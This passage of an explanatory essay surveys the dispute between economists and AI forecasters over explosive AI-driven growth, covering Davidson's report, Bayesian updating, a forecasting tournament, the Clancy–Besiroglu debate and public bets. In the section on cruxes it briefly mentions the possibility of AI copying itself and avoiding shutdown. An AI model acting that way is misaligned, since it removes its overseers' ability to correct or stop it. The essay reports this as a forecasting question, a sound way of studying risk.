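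But economists can use the same history to defend a forecast of 2%. If the economy needed electricity, engines and computers just to keep growing at that rate, it may need AI to do so for the next few decades. Someone could therefore believe AI will be as important as electricity and still expect ordinary growth.

### 10,000 years of acceleration

Over a much longer period, growth has sped up. According to the estimates Davidson uses, world output grew by about 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE. The rate took some 6,000 years to reach 0.3%, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30%.

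Michael Kremer (1993) and David Roodman (2020) explain the acceleration by the same feedback between people and ideas that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. In a simple version, population rises in proportion to technology, and technology's growth rate rises in proportion to population. When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next ones take 500, 250, 125 and so on, and population in the model becomes infinite after 2,000 years.

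Kremer tested the idea on five regions that were cut off from one another 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people have more ideas, the regions that started with the most people should have developed the best technology. By 1500, the ranking by technology matched the ranking by initial population exactly. The chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 120. But population may not be the cause, because larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals that people could farm. Davidson himself asks whether something other than population explains the result better.

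The early figures for world output are also weak, because economists reconstruct them from very little evidence. Davidson accepts that growth may not have accelerated between 5000 BCE and 1500. Most research on very long-run growth emphasizes a single jump around the Industrial Revolution. Davidson's tests suggested that growth was already accelerating before then, but a longer analysis by Ben Garfinkel reached a different conclusion. If there was only one jump, there is no trend of acceleration to extend, although there could be another jump.

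Measurement problems affect the recent record too. According to a summary in *Asterisk Mag 11 Church and State*, Oliver Kim argues that long-run GDP estimates rest on fragile assumptions and fail to capture how technology transforms life. If he is right, modern growth may have been much faster than the official 2%.

Roodman's model overestimates world growth since about 1960 and underestimates it around the Industrial Revolution. Fitted to the long-run data, it gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of growth above 30%, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. But models of this kind typically imply that the world economy should already have been growing by about 7% a year when Davidson wrote in 2021. Growth had actually averaged about 3.5% over the previous 20 years. When Davidson adjusts for today's slower growth, explosive growth arrives about 40 years later.

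Davidson attributes the slowdown to the fall in birth rates, which broke the feedback between people and ideas. This is plausible and fits the timing fairly well. But it means the model's dates are no use as forecasts, because they depend on population still responding to output as it once did. This leaves only the conditional claim that growth should accelerate again if AI can replace workers.

### Which record applies to AI?

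Many people dismiss annual growth of 30% because no country has come close to it. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have misled people in 1750, when growth had never been above 0.3%, and in 5000 BCE. Still, an increase to 30% by 2100 would be faster than any earlier tenfold increase, since even the most recent one took more than 150 years. A forecaster who always predicted that growth wouldn't rise tenfold in the next 80 years would never have been wrong. Davidson answers that these increases have been getting faster, but he has only two of them to compare, and one relies on the weakest data.

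He himself uses both records, giving more weight to the recent one for the near future and to the long one for later in the century. This seems right, and it explains why a prior that makes 30% growth look very unlikely by 2035 shouldn't rule it out by 2100.

Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would lead to explosive growth at more than a third. Together these imply at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century, and his best guess was about 30%. Experts in a survey he cites instead expected world output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them were at least 90% sure that the average would be below 5%. In the survey they saw growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about earlier history or advanced AI, so their answers may partly reflect the data they were shown.

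### Why the arguments change so few minds

Clancy returned to the dispute in *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026). He argues that both sides' arguments are weak evidence, so people mostly keep the beliefs they started with. Those beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it directly about AI. His example of a weak argument is Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes under some assumptions and continues as usual under others, so readers still have to decide which assumptions to believe.

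Clancy admits that his argument is partly circular. If an argument is strong only when it changes minds, then one that doesn't change them must be weak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, avoids this problem by defining the strength of evidence separately:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a large hospital group lets AI take over most of its paperwork. If this is three times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't, someone who hears the news should triple their odds of explosive growth.

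The table applies the rule to two starting beliefs about the chance that world output will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The first, 2.5%, was the superforecasters' final median estimate in a 2022 forecasting tournament, and the second, 25%, was the AI experts'.

| Effect of the evidence on the odds | Someone who starts at 2.5% | Someone who starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts them to a third | 0.8% | 10% |
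| Triples them | 7% | 50% |
| Multiplies them by 13 | 25% | 81% |
| Multiplies them by 100 | 72% | 97% |

Evidence that triples the odds of explosive growth raises the second person's estimate from 25% to 50%, but the first person's only from 2.5% to about 7%. The gap between them grows from 22.5 to about 43 percentage points, although both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. To reach 25%, the first person would need evidence 13 times as likely in a world with explosive growth as in one without it.

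Clancy and Besiroglu were almost as far apart. Moving from Clancy's roughly 15% to Besiroglu's 65% would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about ten. It's hard to think of an economic model that should shift the odds that much, because each model's result depends heavily on its assumptions.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Three independent pieces that each triple the odds would raise someone's probability from 2.5% to 41%. The main arguments in this dispute overlap too much to combine this way. For example, GATE and Davidson's compute-centric model share a key assumption about computing power, so someone who doubts it has reason to discount both.

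Starting beliefs can't explain all of the disagreement, though. If both groups had judged the arguments equally strong, their odds should have moved by the same factor, but in the tournament the superforecasters' estimate halved from 5% while the AI experts' stayed the same. People probably also disagree about what the evidence shows. For example, progress on software tasks is much stronger evidence of fast growth to someone who thinks AI will go on to do other kinds of work than to someone who expects regulation and slow progress in robotics to hold the economy back.

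AI Frontiers is more hopeful. It traces the gap between forecasts to three assumptions that already produce testable predictions. This is compatible with Clancy's view, because people may choose assumptions to fit their priors while the data can't yet show which assumptions are right. Better data would leave less room for priors to decide.

### Where the starting beliefs come from

Of the influences on which historical record each group uses, economists' modeling habits are the best documented. Davidson looked at the models economists use to project world output to 2100 and found that they typically use only data from after 1900. Most also use a constant rate of technological improvement as an input, so they can't predict an acceleration in technology whatever happens to AI.

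Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron argue that economists' models also concentrate on what AI can do now and give too little weight to how fast it spreads and how much of each job it could eventually do (abstract reposted in Brothers Judd Blog's *SUBTRACTING LABOR AND ENERGY COSTS…*, 2026). Their own model corrects for this and predicts about $2 trillion of extra output in the long run. If that is all in the US, it is a gain of around 6%, so the correction doesn't necessarily lead to a forecast of explosive growth.

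Academic economists have also paid AI less attention than one might expect. Hindustan Times' *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists* reports that two months after the pandemic began, nearly a third of the working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a leading US research organization, were about it. Even in 2024, the NBER published more papers about covid than about AI. The article suggests that covid changed the data almost overnight, whereas AI is changing the economy less visibly. Publication norms may also contribute, because reviewers can check a model against past data more easily than a claim about machines that don't exist yet. The paper counts don't show whether either explanation is right.

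Paying more attention to AI might not change economists' forecasts much. The economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues spent hours on their answers and still expected only modest growth after rapid AI progress. Moll and Imas follow AI closely, and they don't expect double-digit growth soon either.

AI researchers are used to a field in which bold extrapolation has often worked. *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* summarizes an essay in which Matthews names Cotra, Wildeford and Aschenbrenner as forecasters who came closer than the consensus and mostly erred by expecting too little progress. This is a reason to take their views on AI progress seriously, although three successful forecasters can't show how well the whole field did. Matthews says the record also affects how he sees predictions of 30% growth. That goes beyond the evidence, because someone can be right about what AI will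 do and wrong about how quickly firms will use it.

Selection could produce the same difference in beliefs even if nobody's job had ever changed their mind, because people who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to work on it than skeptics do. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026) describes how many people in AI and in the rationalist and effective altruist communities came to believe in imminent superintelligence and radical economic change. The two groups may also rarely meet. When Jones lectured in Berkeley in a series on AI risk, Future Economist saw hardly any PhD economists in the audience. Selection may also be happening within economics, since *Hindustan Times* reports that AI economics is moving out of the universities. If the economists most excited about AI leave, those who stay will look more skeptical as a group. These observations fit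 selection, but testing it would require people's forecasts from before they chose their jobs.

People who do the same work can also disagree widely. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two Epoch researchers, Ege and Matthew, differ by a factor of two or three on how long it will take to reach milestones such as sustained GDP growth above 5%.

Financial interest is a possible explanation, but it is hard to test. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* suggests that AI experts may have given higher growth forecasts in the Karger survey partly to promote what they profit from, which it calls "talking your own book". The blog offers no evidence for this. A first test would be to compare the forecasts of the 27 experts who worked in the industry with those of the 25 who worked in policy, though these could differ for other reasons, such as how much each group knows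 about the latest models.

Critics of AI have interests too. *Why smart people make weak arguments* argues that AI threatens the livelihoods of many intellectuals and artists, and that this makes them less careful about the arguments they accept against it. It also suggests that AI leaders are more likely to believe their own hype than to be lying. Both claims are opinions about other people's motives.

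The bet that Moll and Imas publicized is better evidence that people at least believe what they say. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on growth reaching 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. They presumably think the chance is higher, especially because their winnings would matter less to them in an economy that had just boomed. But the bet can't show whether their interests helped form those beliefs.

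## What happened when the two groups argued directly?

Since 2021, economists and takeoff modelers have reviewed each other's work, debated in public and bet money on the outcome. They often conceded individual points, but few of them changed their forecasts much.

### Economists review Davidson's report

Open Philanthropy asked economists to review Davidson's 2021 report. One reviewer, Vollrath, doubted that people would want so much extra output. Another, Benjamin Jones, had written the 2019 model of automation and research with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he thought growth of 30% a year was very unlikely, though he gave no probability.

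Benjamin Jones objected to Davidson's use of the last tenfold rise in growth as a precedent for 30% growth, because the ratio depends on which early growth rate you choose. If you start from 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold to 3%, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. Jones thought history only shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument, but still thought the argument was a good answer to anyone who rejects 30% growth out of hand.

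Benjamin Jones also roughly calculated that 30% growth would make people a thousand times richer in 25 years. The average American income is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so those 25 years would have to bring ten times the gains of all human history. Davidson replied that progress in earlier centuries mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. He preferred to compare ten years of 30% growth with the past century of 3% growth.

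Benjamin Jones accepted that he might have overstated the point. He said he found a decade of such growth more plausible than a century of it, which would make people 250 billion times as rich. So part of the original disagreement was about how long the growth would last.

His main objection was about bottlenecks. In growth models, these usually stop mattering once machines can do every task, but he argued that more machines don't always produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster, and may cause traffic jams. Somebody has to invent a faster way to travel. AI might do that, but inventing requires experiments, and an AI that needed a bigger particle collider would have to wait years for the results. This is a gap in models like GATE, where enough digital workers and capital can produce more of everything.

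Davidson suggested two ways output could rise a lot before such bottlenecks matter. The first was to give everyone the living standard of today's rich. Some people spend more than $1 million a year, while average world output per person was about $10,000. Raising everyone to $1 million would be a hundredfold increase, enough for 18 years of growth at 30% a year.

Davidson thought this wouldn't require much new infrastructure, which is hard to accept. Rich people spend money on large houses, travel and other people's time, and providing all that for eight billion people would take an enormous amount of building. Benjamin Jones objected that most countries don't fully use the technology that already exists, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that Davidson hadn't explained how AI would solve those problems. Davidson answered that poor countries also lack skilled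 workers, and that AI could supply the skills.

His second suggestion was that AI could provide unlimited expert services, such as medical advice, teaching and therapy. Benjamin Jones replied that even if AI became infinitely productive at half of the economy's tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated a fourfold rise.

Davidson and Benjamin Jones both said they were using a standard value for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily tasks replace one another. Davidson used two-thirds. Jones didn't state his value, but his 50% gain implies about 0.37. Published estimates vary too much to show which of them was right. Both also left out people moving from the automated tasks to the others, which could double their results, to threefold for Jones and eightfold for Davidson. At 30% a year, the economy would grow threefold in about four years and eightfold in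 about eight. Even an eightfold increase isn't enough for a decade of explosive growth, unless AI then improves something else that people value. Davidson suggested treatments that greatly extend life.

The two sides came closer to agreeing about politics. Benjamin Jones expected doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to resist being replaced. Davidson agreed that this could delay growth significantly, but thought any region that allowed full automation would eventually outgrow the rest.

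In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek asked what exactly would be growing. GDP counts what people consume and invest in, but most of the energy and maintenance an AI system uses would count only as inputs to something else. He imagined two trading islands. People on one sell oil, and AI systems on the other sell services and double their technology every year. If those services are a small part of what people buy, human GDP grows modestly while the AI economy nearly doubles every year. One of Korinek's central scenarios was such a takeoff, with human GDP fairly stagnant.

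He also warned against extending long-run trends. Someone extrapolating the size of animals when dinosaurs appeared might have predicted creatures tall enough to touch the moon. He thought the useful test was whether the inputs an economy can accumulate have increasing returns, whether or not those inputs are labor. Davidson rewrote parts of the report to use this test.

### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

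In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 169 people made forecasts and discussed them in teams. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts in fields such as AI. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

One question was whether world output would, in any year by 2100, exceed its previous annual peak by more than 15%. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median answers below, from the end of the tournament and from a survey a few months later. The survey also included a question about "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the same jump in world output.

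| Group | Tournament: by 2100 | Later survey: by 2100 | Later survey: "transformative AI" by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% | 3% | 3.8% |
| All experts | 19% | 10% | 16% |
| AI experts | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) | 15% (23 people) |

Hadshar gives no starting figures, so her results don't confirm other accounts in which the superforecasters' estimate halved during the tournament while the AI experts' stayed the same.

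A bigger problem is that the 25% figure comes from only five people, too few to represent the views of AI experts. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the later survey, their median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, though, so respondents may have thought less carefully about their answers.

The survey answers are also inconsistent. All three groups gave a lower median probability to output jumping by 15% before 2100 than before 2070, even though any jump before 2070 also counts as one before 2100. The AI experts' estimate tripled when the question used the term "transformative AI". Some of the apparent gap between the groups may therefore come from how the institute phrased the question and who chose to answer it.

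The forecasters' record so far doesn't show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025, on subjects including renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. Both groups therefore have reason to expect faster AI progress, but not necessarily faster economic growth.

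### Eight weeks of argument

The institute then tried a more intensive approach. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that participants spent 25 to 100 hours each, with a median of 80 hours for the skeptics and 31 for the worried group.

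The two groups argued about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so the project is only indirect evidence about the dispute over growth. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell only from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than because the skeptics had persuaded them.

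Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. They also mostly agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed about growth in the same way.

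Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the near-term economic effects of AI weren't strong cruxes. Someone could therefore be surprised by GDP growth in 2030 without changing their mind much about catastrophe.

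The institute concluded that the two groups had different views of how the world works. Skeptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the worried group gave such arguments more weight. A reader of the institute's summary suggested a simpler explanation, that people who predict something unprecedented have to rely on theory because there are no historical examples.

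### Clancy and Besiroglu in Asterisk

Clancy and Besiroglu debated in the spring of 2023. Besiroglu's best argument was that AI would probably differ from earlier automation. Each older machine took over a small part of production, and firms had to reorganize around it. AI that could do whatever people do would take over many kinds of work at once, and adding computing power could replace much of the engineering that earlier automation needed.

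He argued that growth would probably be explosive even if AI could only ever do three quarters of all tasks. As AI did those tasks and workers moved to the remaining quarter, output could rise ten- to a hundredfold. The weak-links formula gives this range for elasticities of substitution between tasks from 0.4 to 0.7, if everyone can change tasks.

However, this argument works only if automation happens faster than Besiroglu suggested. He thought growth would still be explosive if automation took a few decades. Over 20 years, a hundredfold rise averages 26% a year, but a tenfold rise averages only 12%, well short of the roughly 20% that counted as explosive in their debate.

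Clancy replied that machines had already taken over the work of dockers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, yet growth had stayed near 2%. He also pointed out that AI's computing power had grown enormously over the past decade without speeding up the economy. The second point is weak because AI was still doing very little of the economy's work in 2023.

Clancy's strongest argument was that many small obstacles could add up. A robot may have to learn a trade as slowly as a human apprentice, because no faster source of data exists. Crops need time to grow, and people have only so many hours a day to watch films. If rival advertisers or political parties all get better AI, they may work much harder to beat each other without producing anything more that people value. Clancy expected people to overcome many of these obstacles, but more slowly than AI optimists think.

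Besiroglu answered several of these objections directly. He argued that engineers could test dozens of rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, studying the explosion and trying again a year later. He also argued that a scarce material can limit growth only if the economy can't do without it, even advanced technology can't replace it, and nobody can increase the supply tenfold. These are good replies to particular obstacles, but Clancy argued that explosive growth requires overcoming nearly all of them. Clancy also noticed that Besiroglu assumed his conclusion in some of his replies. For example, Besiroglu expected governments to remove restrictions on AI because its benefits would be so great, but the benefits would be that great only if the other obstacles had already gone.

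By the end, Besiroglu had widened his estimate to a range, while Clancy gave no new number. Clancy connected his doubts about growth models to his doubts about AI. He wrote that if intelligence isn't enough to predict a world so unlike our own, then much more intelligent machines may change the world less than people expect. He suggested meeting again once GDP per person had tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.

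### Working on the same models

Some people from the two groups have worked together instead. Davidson and Korinek wrote their paper on automated research with Basil Halperin and Houlden, and Epoch AI built GATE so that users could enter their own assumptions. Such work has settled some of the theory, and even Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary model can produce explosive growth. But even with a shared model, researchers can't settle whether the conditions for explosive growth will hold unless they also agree on what numbers to put into it.

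In the survey by Karger and colleagues, another joint project, the economists explained their modest growth forecasts by pointing to aging populations, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants. Several also doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth.

### What the bets show

In an August 2026 post on X, Ben Moll proposed the largest bet, and the parties agreed on terms within two days. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, US real GDP per person in some quarter before the end of 2033 has to be at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Recovering from a recession isn't enough, because if GDP per person fell by 12% and then rose by 16%, it would be only 2% above its earlier peak.

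In *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes two earlier bets that Matthew Barnett made on explosive growth, one against Ted Sanders and one against Caplan himself. Caplan expects politics to prevent such growth. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when a building permit can take a decade, although his bet only requires a rise of 30%. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who expects AI to change the economy dramatically but isn't sure whether for better or worse.

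| Bet | First side wins if | Deadline | Stakes | First side's break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US GDP per person is 15% above its earlier peak | end of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |
| Barnett against Sanders | world output or energy use is 30% above its earlier peak | start of 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000, in shares | 20% |
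| Barnett against Caplan | world output is 30% above its earlier peak | start of 2043 | $500 against $2,000, in shares | 20% |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | world output is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it | end of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |

The last column shows how likely the event must be for the first side to expect neither a gain nor a loss:

break-even probability = own stake ÷ (own stake + opponent's stake)

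MacAskill's side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20% ($60,000 ÷ $300,000), because winning $240,000 one time in five makes up for losing $60,000 the other four times.

The bettors may disagree about the odds of explosive growth even though their percentages are similar. Output would reach four times its 2024 level if it grew only 7.2% a year for 20 years, and Karnofsky also wins if a catastrophe halves output. Accepting the bet also shows only whether a person's estimate is above or below a threshold. MacAskill would accept if he thought fast growth had a 25% chance or a 90% chance, and Moll would accept if he put it at 1% or 19%. Marginal Revolution says the disagreement is genuine and sides with Moll.

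Even those limits hold only if a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. Suppose a dollar is worth only half as much to the bettors after a boom, because they are richer. MacAskill's side would then need a 33% chance of fast growth to break even, and Moll's side could accept the bet at any probability below 33%, because a payout after a boom is worth less to both sides. Someone who thought the chance was 25% should therefore refuse to bet on fast growth but agree to bet against it.

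The opposite could be true for a worker who owns no shares and fears losing her job to AI. She might need money most after a boom, so she could sensibly bet on fast growth as insurance even if she thought it was only 10% likely.

The contracts deal with some of these problems. Moll and MacAskill's side adjust the stakes for inflation, which protects their buying power but doesn't make up for everyone being richer. Barnett's bets use shares in large US companies because, as Caplan explains, $2,000 could be a trivial amount by 2043 if Barnett is right. Shares worth three times as much after a boom as without one would exactly offset a dollar being worth a third as much. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, so his own wealth matters less. But such a charity might have less use for the money if AI had already transformed the economy.

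The bettors also have to trust each other. Moll and his opponents haven't put any money aside, so the winners will have to trust the losers to pay. Karnofsky and Caplan agreed to count production that official statistics might miss, such as factories that AI systems run in space for their own purposes. This partly addresses Korinek's worry that GDP could overlook an AI economy. But somebody has to estimate the missing output, and Karnofsky agreed to let Caplan be the judge.
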